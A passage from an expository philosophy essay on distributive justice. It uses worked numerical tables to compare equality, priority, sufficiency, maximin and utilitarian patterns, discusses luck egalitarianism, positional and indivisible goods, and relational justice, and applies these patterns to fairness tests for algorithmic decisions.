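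Concern for the worst off could also grow as a society does better. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, take this idea from medical triage, where doctors normally give priority to the sickest patients but in a disaster turn to those most likely to survive. In a simple version of their rule, the value *v* of a distribution also sets the weight of its lowest level:

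*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest level

Solving for *v* gives the average divided by (1 + average − lowest level). Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.3 and 0.6, and the only ventilator would raise either chance by half. Treating the weaker patient gives (0.45, 0.6), with a value of about 0.49, and treating the stronger gives (0.3, 0.9), with a value of about 0.46, so the ventilator would go to the weaker patient. If both patients' initial chances were a third as large, the values would be about 0.17 and 0.18, and it would go to the stronger. In both cases, maximin favors the weaker patient and maximizing the sum favors the stronger.

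## The four patterns applied to the same choices

Suppose four people could have any of the five distributions of well-being below, each written with the worst-off person first. A level of 10 counts as enough, and priority uses square-root weights. The best score in each column is in bold, which is the lowest figure for gaps and shortfalls and the highest for everything else.

| Distribution | Average gap (equality) | Lowest level (maximin) | People with enough (headcount) | Total shortfall | Sum of square roots (priority) | Plain sum |
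|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (6, 6, 6, 6) | **0** | 6 | 0 | 16 | 9.80 | 24 |
| Q (7, 8, 9, 9) | 0.88 | **7** | 0 | **7** | 11.47 | 33 |
| R (1, 10, 10, 10) | 3.38 | 1 | **3** | 9 | 10.49 | 31 |
| S (4, 9, 9, 36) | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 | **14.00** | 58 |
| T (1, 1, 1, 100) | 37.13 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 13.00 | **103** |

Every distribution is best under at least one rule, and the two sufficiency rules select different ones. Headcounting selects R, where three people have enough. Minimising the total shortfall selects Q, where nobody has enough but everybody is close. Giving priority only below the threshold also selects Q, while the shift formula, which gives units above the threshold a quarter of the weight, selects S. The headcounting result depends heavily on where the threshold is. R is the sole winner only if the threshold is above 9 and no higher than 10. At 7, Q wins because everyone has enough,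 and at 11, S and T tie because one person has enough in each.

Priority doesn't always select S either. With the Atkinson function, T is best if γ is below about 0.42, S is best from there to about 1.9, and Q is best above that. Combining equality with the average level gives the same sequence, followed by P. If the average gap is multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the average level, T is best for weights below about 0.45, S up to about 0.56, Q up to about 2.6, and P above that. Two people can therefore make the same choice even if they disagree about whether gaps matter in themselves, and two prioritarians can choose differently if they use different values of γ.

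P and R are much harder to defend than the other three. All four people are better off in Q than in P, so anyone who accepts the Pareto condition must reject P. Pareto and Pigou-Dalton together also rule out R, because we can turn R into Q by steps that each count as an improvement:

1. Start from (1, 10, 10, 10) and move 2 units from the second person to the first, which gives (3, 8, 10, 10).
2. Move 1 unit from the third person to the first, and then 1 from the fourth, which gives (5, 8, 9, 9).
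3. Give the first person 2 extra units, which gives (7, 8, 9, 9).

No such steps settle the choice between Q, S and T. Two people can have 9 units in both Q and S, so by separability the choice between them reduces to (7, 8) or (4, 36) for the other two. Moving from Q to S, one person would lose 3 units and the other would gain 28. People who accept both conditions can still disagree about whether that gain is large enough to justify the loss.

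### Which rules satisfy which conditions

| Rule | Anonymity | Pareto | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone (average gap) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equality combined with the average level | Yes | If the weight on equality is low | Yes | No | Yes |
| Priority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficiency by headcount | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
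| Sufficiency by total shortfall | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Only when everyone gains | Only when the lowest level rises | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Equality alone fails Pareto because it ranks P above Q. Headcounting also fails Pareto: nobody has enough in either P or Q, so it ranks them equally. Total shortfall does not count gains above the threshold, so the best-off person in S could fall from 36 to 10 without affecting the score. Maximin counts only gains to the worst off.

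The sum fails Pigou-Dalton because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Total shortfall fails for the same reason when both people are below the threshold. Maximin is indifferent to a transfer from the person at 36 in S to someone at 9, because the lowest level remains 4. Headcounting can even favour taking from the worse off, as when it ranks (0, 10) above (1, 9).

Equality fails separability because everyone's level affects the gaps between people. These gaps add up to 7 in Q and 96 in S, so equality favours Q. If the two people at 9 were at 36 in both options, the totals would be 115 and 96, and equality would favour S. Taking account of the average level doesn't always prevent such reversals. Maximin fails separability too, because it ranks Q above S but would rank them equally if those two people were at 3 in both options.

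Headcounting and leximin fail continuity. Under headcounting, R would drop from first place to a tie for last if the three people at 10 in R fell to 9.99. Leximin ranks R above T, but would rank T higher if the worst-off person in R fell to 0.99.

Since headcounting fails three of the five conditions, its defenders need other reasons to accept it. In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) prove that it is the only ranking with four properties. The first two are separability and a weak form of Pareto, on which a gain never makes things worse. The third is that there is some level such that having everyone at that level is better than having one person below it and all the others equal to one another, however high the others are. The fourth, "absolute individual improvement", says that if one distribution is better than another, raising someone in the better one to the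 highest possible level cannot make it the worse of the two, however that person's level changes in the other.

The sum violates the fourth property. If 10 is the highest possible level, the sum ranks (9, 2) above (1, 5), by 11 to 6. If the first person instead has 10 in the first option and 8 in the second, the order reverses, because (10, 2) adds up to 12 and (8, 5) to 13. The reversal seems reasonable, since the first person now has only 2 units at stake and the second still has 3. Alcantud and colleagues do not present the four properties as compelling. They say that the fourth can have extremely inegalitarian consequences, and that anyone who finds one of the properties unacceptable should reject headcounting.

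### Two generations

Page applies the patterns to a choice between three environmental policies. Each policy affects the well-being of two generations of equal size whose lives do not overlap.

| Policy | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate conservation | 49 | 46 | 95 | 13.78 |
| No conservation | 55 | 45 | 100 | 14.12 |
| Radical conservation | 40 | 40 | 80 | 12.65 |

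Page says that egalitarians have at least some reason to prefer radical conservation, utilitarians would choose no conservation, and prioritarians would choose moderate conservation because its worst-off generation does better than the worst-off generation under either alternative. But that is a maximin reason. A prioritarian also has to weigh the first generation's gain of 6 from abandoning conservation against the second generation's loss of 1. With square-root weights, the gain counts for more, so she would choose no conservation, as a utilitarian would.

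Stronger priority can reverse this, but only if γ is above about 14. At that value, a small benefit to someone at 45 counts nearly 17 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 55, and a benefit to someone at 10 counts more than 16,000 times as much as one to someone at 20.

Surveys of attitudes to health inequality suggest that many people favour very strong priority. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, found a median γ of 10.95 among 244 members of the public. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, a national survey, found a median of 9.1. Either figure would still lead to no conservation. But estimates vary widely. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 British studies, includes estimates from about 6 to about 29 and two studies that found no aversion.

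These figures are hard to apply to Page's case. Robson and colleagues calculate that their median weights health gains to the poorest fifth of people six to seven times as heavily as gains to the richest fifth. At a γ of 10.95, a weight of 7 arises when levels of health differ by only about a fifth. The same γ would give a person at 10 almost 2,000 times the weight of a person at 20, and probably few respondents meant to endorse that.

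The best policy under equality or sufficiency also depends on which version of the principle we use. In the formula that combines equality with the average level, radical conservation is best only if the weight on equality is above 5. A policy of no conservation is best at a weight of 0.5 or less, where the formula satisfies Pareto for populations of any size. Page holds that if the threshold is 50, a sufficientarian would choose no conservation, because only that policy gives anyone enough. Headcounting gives this result, but minimising shortfall does not decide between moderate conservation and no conservation, because the shortfall per pair of people, one from each generation, is 5 under both.

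Page observes that adding more generations would change the comparison, since only radical conservation can maintain its level of well-being indefinitely. If each trend continued in a straight line, a third generation would have 43 under moderate conservation, 35 under no conservation and 40 under radical conservation. Moderate conservation would then be best under the sum, maximin and every strength of priority. No conservation would still be best under headcounting, because the first generation would still be the only one above 50. With five generations, the lowest level under moderate conservation would be 37, so radical conservation would be best under maximin, while moderate conservation would still be best under the sum and square-root priority.

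### When the patterns agree

The patterns are most likely to agree when the total is fixed and there is enough for everyone. If four people share 40 units of well-being and the threshold is 10, giving each person 10 is best under equality, priority, maximin and both sufficiency rules, and no other division has a larger sum. With only 36 units, equality, priority and maximin still favour equal shares of 9, but headcounting ranks (6, 10, 10, 10) higher.

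Patterns can also agree when the total varies. In another of Page's examples, the options are everyone at 50, half at 40 and half at 70, or half at 20 and half at 80. With a sufficiency threshold of 50, equality, maximin and both sufficiency rules favour the first option. Page says priority does too, but with square-root weights the second option scores higher, by 14.69 to 14.14 for each pair of people. Priority favours the first option only when γ is above about 2.5.

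In practice, a single policy often helps the worst off, narrows gaps and brings people up to the threshold. Page argues that climate change will prevent many future people from living decent lives, increase inequality and harm the worst off, so all three patterns support limiting it. If the people it would harm are poor and protecting them is cheap, maximizing the sum of well-being will usually require the same policies. The patterns are more likely to differ on how much to spend, especially when helping the worst off is expensive or some people cannot reach the threshold.

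Page illustrates this with three situations in which the threshold is 100. In "triage insufficiency", everyone is at 75, and we could move half the people up to 100 by letting the other half fall to 50. Page considers it a strength of sufficiency that it supports this change, but only the headcount version, which counts how many people reach the threshold, does. The total and the combined shortfall would stay the same, and equality, priority and maximin oppose the change. It is the reverse of a Pigou-Dalton transfer, because it takes a third of what some people have and gives it to others who were no worse off.

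In "radical insufficiency", half the people could rise from 75 to 100 and the rest from 150 to 200. Every rule except equality alone supports this. In "hopeless insufficiency", everyone could rise from 50 to 99, just below the threshold of 100. Page says sufficiency apparently cannot explain why we should help, and suggests such cases are rare enough to set aside. But helping cuts each person's shortfall from 50 to 1, so a rule that minimises total shortfall supports it. Among the sufficiency rules in the first table, only headcounting has this problem.

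### Rules that change with the situation

Each pattern gives attractive answers in some cases and unattractive ones in others, so one might use different patterns in different circumstances. Page mentions a rule that puts sufficiency first whenever at least some people can reach the threshold, and uses equality or priority when everyone is above it or everyone is below it. If putting sufficiency first means maximising the number of people who reach the threshold, the rule doesn't solve one of Page's own problem cases. Suppose the threshold is 100, and we can either have 99 per cent of people at 10 and 1 per cent at 100, or have everyone at 99. The rule selects the first option because some people can reach the threshold.

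The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism defines a better version. It first compares distributions by priority-weighted well-being, counting only well-being up to the threshold, and breaks ties by the sum of well-being above it. This rule puts everyone at 99. It selects Q from the five distributions in the first table. But it still gives people below the threshold absolute priority, so it faces Knight's excessiveness objection.

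Changing rules from one comparison to the next can also produce contradictions. Suppose we compare sums when someone in either option is below 5, as in an emergency, and use maximin otherwise. Then (6, 6) is better than (5, 20) by maximin, and (5, 20) is better than (4, 15) by the sum. But (4, 15) is also better than (6, 6) by the sum, so the rankings form a cycle.

A single ranking of all distributions avoids this, even if it resembles different patterns in different places. Roemer (2004) defends such a ranking in *Eclectic distributional ethics*. Utilitarians, prioritarians, sufficientarians and defenders of maximin all offer examples that seem to compel us to accept their view and reject the others. Roemer argues that an attractive ethic agrees with each of them in a different region of the possible states of society, and that none of maximin, priority and maximizing the sum is right everywhere.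 If so, a convincing example supports a pattern only for situations like the one it describes.

According to Echenique and colleagues, Roemer marks the regions with fixed thresholds in individual welfare, such as the boundary between a "tolerable death" and a "worthwhile life". Cato and Chung count Roemer among the theorists committed to continuity, so the ranking should not jump where one region meets another. Defenders of an eclectic view still need a reason for where they put the boundaries. Page similarly warns that pluralism needs support beyond its fit with our intuitions about particular cases, since those intuitions may only reflect the beliefs of our own group.

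Echenique and colleagues let the overall welfare of society, rather than individual thresholds, determine how much inequality matters. A simple switch between rules can fail here too. Suppose the two patients have survival chances of 0.3 and 0.6, and a ventilator would raise either chance by half, to 0.45 or 0.9. The hospital maximises the average chance in a crisis and the lowest chance (maximin) in normal times, and a crisis means that welfare, measured by whichever rule is in use, is below 0.5. If the hospital assumes there is a crisis, it treats the stronger patient, and the average is 0.6, which is not a crisis. If it assumes times are normal, it treats the weaker patient, and the lowest chance is 0.45, which is a crisis, so each assumption contradicts its own result.

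They solve this by requiring the welfare level used to choose the rule to match the level the rule produces. In the general model, society considers a set of ways to weight people and scores each distribution by the weighting that gives it the lowest value. If the set contains only equal weights, the score is average welfare, and if it contains every weighting, the score is the welfare of the worst-off person. For triage, the set grows as welfare rises, so the rule moves gradually from the sum towards maximin. Anyone who prefers an unequal distribution to an equal one must then still prefer it when both are scaled down by the same proportion.

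In one example, weak patients have a 0.1 chance of survival without a ventilator and strong patients have a 0.5 chance. A ventilator doubles either chance. If there are ventilators for 60 per cent of patients, the rule puts weak patients first when they make up less than 20 per cent of all patients, and strong patients first when weak patients make up more than that. With fewer ventilators, the rule switches to strong patients at a lower percentage of weak patients.

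This approach violates separability. If two patients with chances of 0.1 and 0.2 are the only people, the simple version of the rule gives the ventilator to the stronger. If we add eight people whose chances are 0.9 whatever we do, the rule gives it to the weaker, because society as a whole is doing well. Echenique and colleagues want this result, since crisis standards of care are supposed to depend on the condition of the whole community. A prioritarian will ask why the presence of eight people with nothing at stake should determine which patient gets treated.

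Changes in hospital practice are weak evidence that the right pattern changes. In normal times, doctors can treat the sickest patient first because the others lose little by waiting, but in a disaster those who wait may die. A doctor who always tried to save the most lives could therefore treat the sickest first on an ordinary day and those most likely to survive first in a disaster.

In another version of the model, concern for the worst off grows as welfare falls. Echenique and colleagues suggest that incomes of $50,000 each may be better than $95,000 and $25,000, while $190,000 and $50,000 may be better than $100,000 each. The second pair of options is exactly double the first, so the sum, maximin and every Atkinson ranking must rank the equal and unequal incomes the same way in both comparisons. The new model can rank them differently, but so can an ordinary rule with fixed weights. If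 each dollar above $50,000 counts a quarter as much as a dollar below it, the equal incomes score higher in the first comparison (100,000 to 86,250) and the unequal incomes score higher in the second (135,000 to 125,000). This rule is the shift version of sufficiency, and it preserves separability.

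## The same pattern with a different good or different recipients

So far the pattern has varied, while the good has mostly been well-being and the recipients mostly individuals. Changing the good or the recipients while keeping the pattern can alter the result just as much. This assumes that the choices of pattern, good and recipients are independent, which not everyone accepts. Some philosophers have thought that if justice is concerned with the effects of luck, it follows that people should have equal shares.

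### Does neutralising luck require equality?

Luck egalitarians think it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. On most versions, something counts as luck if the person isn't responsible for it, so a genetic disease counts but a lost bet does not. They often describe their aim as neutralising luck, and this aim seems to explain why they favour equality.

The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned that explanation in *Justice without Constitutive Luck* (1993) and again in a 2001 symposium debate with Arneson. She accepted that luck and responsibility can help determine what society should redistribute, but argued that they cannot determine how to redistribute it.

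The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* illustrates her argument with two people stranded on separate islands, one fertile and one arid. Suppose their harvests are 20 and 6, and a powerful outsider then dumps a shipload of fertiliser on the arid island, raising its harvest to 20. Neither person had any control over the ship, so the equal harvests are as much a matter of luck as the unequal ones were. Since equality can arise without removing luck, the aim of removing luck cannot justify equality.

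Hurley also argued that "bad luck" is ambiguous. It can mean having less than other people through luck. Removing bad luck in this sense produces equality only because the definition already compares people with one another. It can also mean having less than one might have had. If good weather would have given one farmer 20 and another 12, compensating both for a drought produces the unequal distribution (20, 12). We may not even be able to say what people would have had without luck. *Just deserts come with a topping of luck*, a Times Higher Education review of Hurley's later book, also raises this difficulty.

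Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who wrote the Stanford entry, suggests that "neutralising luck" is shorthand for removing the *differential* effects of luck on people's interests. An affirmative action programme can similarly neutralise the effects of sexism on university admissions without abolishing sexism. On this reading, the shipload of fertiliser does neutralise luck, because it removes the difference between the harvests. Richard Arneson replies that equality is the default position, and responsibility explains when departures from it are acceptable. G. A. Cohen answers that neutralising luck is too close to a definition of egalitarianism to be an argument for it, just as promoting utility is no argument for utilitarianism.

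People who defend luck egalitarianism with these replies still concede Hurley's point about patterns. Anyone who sets out to remove only the differential effects of luck has already decided that differences matter, and a default of equality needs its own justification. Other patterns can also take account of luck. A sufficientarian could limit the objection to cases where people lack enough through no fault or choice of their own, although most sufficientarians think people are entitled to a minimum however they behave. Arneson has defended a form of prioritarianism in which a benefit counts for more the lower a person's lifetime expectation of well-being and the more she deserves the benefit.

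Even among egalitarians, the aim leaves much unsettled. In the Stanford entry's example, four people differ in talent, which is assumed to be a matter of luck, and in effort, which is not. The fifth column shows the entry's redistribution, and the last column shows another, added here, with the same total.

| Person | Talent | Effort | Actual reward | First redistribution | Second redistribution |
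|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | 10 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Beatrice | High | High | 30 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Claude | Low | High | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Dorothy | High | Low | 20 | 17.5 | 15 |

Both redistributions reward equal effort equally and greater effort more. We can't work out whether the extra effort should earn 5 units or 10 just from knowing that talent is a matter of luck and effort is not.

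### Converting money into well-being

The choice of good doesn't determine the pattern, but it affects what the pattern requires. Amartya Sen stressed that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. For example, we might have 30 units of money to divide between two people. The first gets 1 unit of well-being from each unit of money, and the second, perhaps because of a disability, gets half a unit.

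| Rule | Money | Well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality or maximin for money | (15, 15) | (15, 7.5) | 22.5 |
| Equality or maximin for well-being | (10, 20) | (10, 10) | 20 |
| Square-root priority for well-being | (20, 10) | (20, 5) | 25 |
| Sum of well-being | (30, 0) | (30, 0) | 30 |

Two egalitarians who agree on the pattern can therefore disagree about whether the second person should get half or two-thirds of the money. Each will regard the other's division as unequal. Sen used a similar case against utilitarianism, which gives the least money to the person who benefits least from it.

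In the third row, which uses square-root weights, the second person gets less money than the first, even though she ends up much worse off. Her low level of well-being gives each additional unit more weight, but a unit of money gives her only half as much well-being as it gives the first person. At γ = 1 these effects cancel out and both people get the same amount of money. She gets the larger share only when γ is above 1, and her share approaches 20 as γ rises. A prioritarian who thinks that disability calls for extra resources therefore has to give strong priority to the worse off, as well as choose the right currency.

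Sufficiency has the same problem. If "enough" means 12 units of money, any split from (12, 18) to (18, 12) gives both people enough, but the second person has at most 9 units of well-being. If "enough" means 10 units of well-being, only (10, 20) gives both people enough.

The reason for a low rate of conversion may matter too. The Stanford entry describes someone who deliberately cultivates a taste for leisure driving when she can reasonably expect petrol to stay cheap, but the price then rises steeply. She chose the taste but not its cost, so whether she has suffered bad luck depends on whether we ask about the taste or the cost. Luck egalitarians can use this distinction to decide whether to compensate her. Hurley agrees that responsibility affects which shortfalls count, and the pattern then applies to those.

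### Positional goods

Levelling down seems pointless when the good is health or sight, because taking it from one person doesn't help another. With positional goods, such as a head start in a competition, removing one person's advantage often helps the others.

Suppose two applicants compete for one job, and each applicant's chance of getting it is her share of their combined hours of coaching. If one has 30 hours and the other has 10, their chances are 75 and 25 per cent. If the first applicant loses 20 hours, both have 10 hours and a 50 per cent chance. This is levelling down in hours of coaching, but in chances of getting the job it is a transfer of 25 percentage points from the better off to the worse off, which is an improvement under the Pigou-Dalton condition.

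The choice of currency therefore determines whether the levelling-down objection applies. An egalitarian who wants to equalize coaching may seem willing to destroy something valuable for the sake of a pattern, when she really cares about people's chances. The Pareto condition is also implausible for positional goods measured in quantities, because more coaching for one applicant makes the other worse off even if the other's hours stay the same.

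Few goods are purely positional, however, and coaching may also teach the applicants something. If each percentage point and each hour of coaching, for its own sake, are worth 1 unit of well-being, the unequal hours give (105, 35) and the equal hours give (60, 60). Cutting the first applicant's coaching then lowers total well-being by 20 units but still helps the second applicant. Maximin favours the cut, maximising the sum rules it out, and priority favours it only if γ exceeds a threshold slightly above 1. This is an ordinary conflict between two people's interests, so even someone who rejects telic egalitarianism can support the cut.

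### Goods that cannot be divided

A single dose of a drug cannot be shared between two patients if half a dose cures nobody. Giving it to one of them produces an unequal outcome, and the only equal outcome is for neither to get it. A fair coin toss would give each patient a one-half chance of getting the dose. Someone who defends the toss on grounds of equality is applying equality to the chance of getting the drug rather than to the drug itself.

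Sen's conversion problem arises for chances as well as for money, because equal chances need not be equally valuable. If the drug would give one patient 40 more years and the other 10, a fair coin gives them expected gains of 20 and 5 years. Equalising the expected gains would require giving the first patient only a one-fifth chance, so that each could expect 8 years. The total expected gain would then fall from 25 years to 16.

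A lottery also doesn't remove inequality of outcomes. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, imagine a bank clerk who tosses a coin to decide each loan application. Every applicant has the same chance, but one may get a loan while another who is equally able to repay gets nothing. The coin toss therefore satisfies an egalitarian about chances but not an egalitarian about loans.

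Equalizing chances seems right for the drug but not for the loans, since the bank could use a better procedure. In an example the Stanford entry takes from Brian Barry, a caste society assigns each baby to a caste by a fair lottery. Everyone has the same prospects at birth, yet the society does not seem just, and it is far from clear that the lottery makes it any less unjust. This is a problem for Peter Vallentyne, who defends equality of initial prospects as the aim of justice. Equal chances are easiest to accept as a substitute for equal shares when equal shares are impossible or would benefit nobody, which is not the case in a society that could abolish its castes.

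### Groups and their members

Changing the recipients can reverse a ranking even when the good stays the same. In group A, one person is at 2 and another is at 18. In group B, both people are at 9. The group averages are 10 and 9, so maximin gives a small benefit to someone in B if it is applied to group averages, but to the person at 2 if it is applied to individuals.

Equality behaves similarly. Giving each person in B one extra unit makes the averages equal, but the gap of 16 inside A remains. You also can't tell much from an average about how many people have enough. Hertweck and colleagues compare two groups whose averages are misleading in opposite ways. The following figures fit their description, with 10 as the threshold for having enough.

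| Group | 95 per cent of members | 5 per cent of members | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Second | 9.9 | 50 | 11.9 |

If a rule requires each group's average to reach 10, the second group meets it even though 95 per cent of its members fall below 10, while the first group fails it even though only 5 per cent do. No sufficientarian could accept this result if 10 is the amount people need to survive.

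The mistake is to treat a group as though it had a life that could go well or badly. The person at 2 gains nothing from sharing a label with someone at 18. But there are better reasons to compare groups. They may hold some goods collectively, such as land or official recognition of a language. Differences between them may also be evidence of discrimination, which a list of individual levels cannot show.

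### Lives and their moments

The same four numbers can describe two people at two stages of life. A is at 2 in youth and 18 in old age, while B is at 9 throughout. Maximin over whole lives gives priority to B, who has the lower lifetime average, whereas maximin over moments gives priority to A's youth.

Averaging is easier to defend for lives than for groups. A person with a well-being of 2 in youth and 18 later will herself enjoy the good years, so they can compensate her for the bad ones. Treating moments as separate recipients ignores this. If we add the square roots of well-being at each moment, a life of (9, 9) scores 6 and a life of (2, 18) scores about 5.7, so the life with less total well-being counts as better. Many people would reasonably choose the second life, just as they choose years of hard training for a career.

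Still, Parfit's case of Ruth, who has had the better life overall but is suffering now, suggests that compensation has limits. In O'Neill's case, two groups take turns oppressing each other. Their lives may be equally good overall, although at any given time one group is dominating the other. Someone who objects to this might apply equality to moments, or might think domination is wrong even if lifetime totals are equal.

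### Patterns in algorithmic fairness

Some researchers who study automated decisions about loans, jobs and medical treatment have made the separation explicit. They measure how an algorithm's decisions affect different groups, and many of their standard tests require some statistic, such as the rate of approval, to be equal across groups. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, treat a fairness test as a combination of four choices:

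- how to measure the benefit or harm to the people affected, which they call utility
- which groups to compare
- which features, such as need or merit, give people different claims to benefit
- which pattern the benefits should follow

The standard fairness tests share the pattern of equality but differ in which good they apply it to and who has a claim to that good. One test, for example, requires a bank to approve the same proportion of men and women among the applicants who would repay their loans. Here the good is loan approval, and the assumption is that only people who would repay have a claim to it.

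The companion paper *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when the pattern changes. In its example, a loan is worth 10 units to someone who repays it, and a refusal leaves such a person 1 unit worse off. With invented approval rates of 60 per cent for women who would repay and 80 per cent for men who would, the average benefits are 5.6 and 7.8. The bank could satisfy equality by approving fewer men, but under maximin it has no reason to do that and should approve more women instead.

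The measure of utility can matter just as much. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that leaves some patients with severe side effects. An untreated patient loses 0.4 of a healthy year. A treated patient loses nothing if she avoids the side effects and 0.8 if she doesn't. Treatment therefore benefits a patient on average only if her chance of avoiding side effects is above one half. In the example, fewer patients from a minority group have such a chance, so doctors treat fewer of them.

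A rule requiring equal rates of treatment would make doctors treat additional minority patients who could expect to be harmed. A patient with a 30 per cent chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.56 of a year with treatment and 0.4 without it. If doctors also treated fewer majority patients, both groups could end up worse off. Replacing equality of treatments with maximin for treatments would not solve the problem, because maximin would also favour more treatment for the minority, so the rule has to take into account how treatment affects people.

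Baumann and colleagues apply all four patterns to average utility for each group. Equality requires equal averages, sufficiency requires each average to reach a threshold, and maximin selects the decision rule with the highest average for the worst-off group. We can test a single distribution for equality or sufficiency, but maximin requires comparing the available alternatives. All three also have the problems that come with using averages.

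Priority is harder to recognise. For two groups, Baumann and colleagues multiply the lower average by a fixed number *k*, greater than 1, and add the higher average. This equals the sum plus (*k* − 1) times the lower average, so it is a compromise between the sum and maximin. The weight here depends on which group is worse off, whereas in the standard prioritarian formula it depends only on the recipient's own level. The companion paper's verbal description is closer to the standard view because it gives a group's utility more weight the worse off the group is. The 2024 paper by Hertweck and colleagues defines the prioritarian pattern as maximising the plain sum, which is the utilitarian rule.

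These differences affect the rankings. The next table compares two pairs of options for two groups. The second pair adds 100 units to every amount in the first.

| Definition of "priority" | (2, 12) or (5, 8)? | (102, 112) or (105, 108)? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 12) | (102, 112) |
| Double weight for the lower group | (5, 8) | (105, 108) |
| Square-root weights | (5, 8) | (102, 112) |

An engineer who selected "prioritarian" from a menu would need to know which formula she was getting.

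The companion paper also changes the currency, counting only the utility that people gain or lose through the algorithm's decisions, not how well off they are overall. If a rich group gains 3 units from a bank's loans and a poor group gains 5, the rich group counts as worst off, and under maximin the bank should help it first. This approach may suit a bank that is responsible only for its own decisions, but it is not what most philosophers mean by giving priority to the worse off.

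Hertweck and colleagues later proposed applying patterns twice. The first step uses a theory of justice to determine how benefits should be spread among individuals. Since no real system achieves this perfectly, the second step checks whether the failures fall disproportionately on one group. In their example, six people from two equally talented groups earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one version, members of the two groups alternate along the scale. In the other version, one group has the three lowest wages and the other group has the three highest. Maximin, leximin and any other anonymous rule applied to individuals rank the two versions equally. The second step can show what is wrong with the segregated version because it compares how each group fares.

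The second test needs its own pattern. If society should bring everyone up to a threshold, the test might require the same proportion of each group to reach it, but reducing the proportion in every group could meet that requirement. Alternatively, the test could require at least 90 per cent of each group to reach the threshold, which applies sufficiency to groups as well as individuals. Someone who accepts this must tolerate 90 per cent in one group and 100 per cent in another.

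Later work continues to treat the pattern as replaceable. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) tests egalitarian and Rawlsian objectives and notes that its method can also accommodate priority and sufficiency. Outside algorithmic fairness, Basili and colleagues apply their sufficiency rankings to people's capabilities without assuming that sufficiency is a theory of justice.

### Can relations be shared out?

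All these examples assume that people have amounts of some good. Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), argued that much of justice does not fit this model. She accepted that the distribution of material goods matters, but objected to treating rights, power and self-respect as goods of the same kind. A right, for instance, is a relationship that governs what people may do to one another, not a thing that each of them owns. Elizabeth Anderson, whose theory requires that citizens be able to function as equals, likewise argued that egalitarians should care directly about whether people stand as equals and only indirectly about distribution.

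Luck egalitarians can reply that social standing is a good, so a theory of distribution can count it among the goods being distributed. This is partly right, because being despised or ordered about makes a life worse, and a list of people's levels can record that. But turning a relation into a number can lose information. If Ida obeys Jo, Jo obeys Kim and Kim obeys Ida, each commands one person and obeys one. If each person's score is the number of people she commands minus the number she obeys, the scores are (0, 0, 0), the same as if nobody obeyed anybody.

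A better index would give everyone −1 for having a master. The two cases would then be (−1, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 0), and maximin, priority and the sum would all rank the second higher. Only equality would still rank them the same. The reply therefore works only if the index already reflects what is wrong with domination, which is what relational theorists are trying to work out.

Another reply is that the two sides are answering different questions. If some people die young and others die old, and nobody could have prevented it, the distribution may be unfair even though everyone has given others what they owe them. Relational theorists can say that their theory doesn't need to explain that unfairness. They have more trouble when society can still help. Suppose all citizens can function as equals, and we can benefit either those whose lives are going worst or those whose lives are going best.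 The Stanford entry objects that Anderson's view gives no reason to prefer the worst off, as long as the choice doesn't affect anyone's standing.

Jonathan Wolff takes the more moderate view that both distribution and respect matter. To compensate people for a lack of talent, officials may have to make them admit that they have none, and this "shameful revelation" can be humiliating. A luck egalitarian can count the humiliation as a further loss to people who are already badly off. But someone might think it disrespectful to demand the admission even if the compensation more than made up for the distress. On that view, respect limits how society may pursue a fair distribution and isn't simply another good to distribute.

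People who accept the relational view still have to choose a standard for relations. In *Relational Justice*, Bengtson and Nielsen apply sufficiency, holding that a society is just only if its members regard and treat one another as having sufficiently high standing. They set the threshold using Stephen Darwall's idea that respecting someone as a person means letting the fact that she is a person constrain how one behaves towards her. Sufficient standing includes being treated as a dignified person and as a moral equal, but not necessarily as a social equal.

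Bengtson and Nielsen test the view by comparing two societies. In the first, everyone treats everyone, including themselves, as a beast without dignity. In the second, everyone recognises everyone else's dignity and equal moral worth, but the educated exclude the less educated from their circles and the beautiful pity the plain. The second society is clearly better, even though only the first has equal relations. The case resembles levelling down, but it concerns people's standing rather than their well-being. A relational egalitarian can agree that the first society is worse, but they think she then needs some requirement of dignity that doesn't depend on how people compare with one another.

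They distinguish three versions of relational sufficiency:

- On the strictest, inequalities in standing are not unjust once everyone has enough.
- On the shift version, reasons to reduce them remain but change in weight.
- On the "spheric" version, enough standing means different things in different settings. In a democratic election it may require treating others as no less than equals, whereas in science it is compatible with recognising that some people know more.

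The strict version seems to face Casal's objection that sufficiency is indifferent to inequality above the threshold. Bengtson and Nielsen think the objection is weaker here. One person can have a hundred times another's wealth, but it makes little sense to say that one person has a hundred times another's standing when nobody is oppressed or discriminated against. That is true, but an inequality can be harmful even if it can't be measured numerically. The society in which the educated exclude everyone else still seems worse than one in which they do not. Bengtson and Nielsen acknowledge this and favour combining sufficiency with equality.

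The lack of a scale also affects which patterns can apply to relations. Headcounting requires only judging whether each person has enough standing, while maximin requires judging whose standing is lowest. Priority requires comparing the size of one person's gain in standing with that of another's loss, and it is hard to see what the unit would be.

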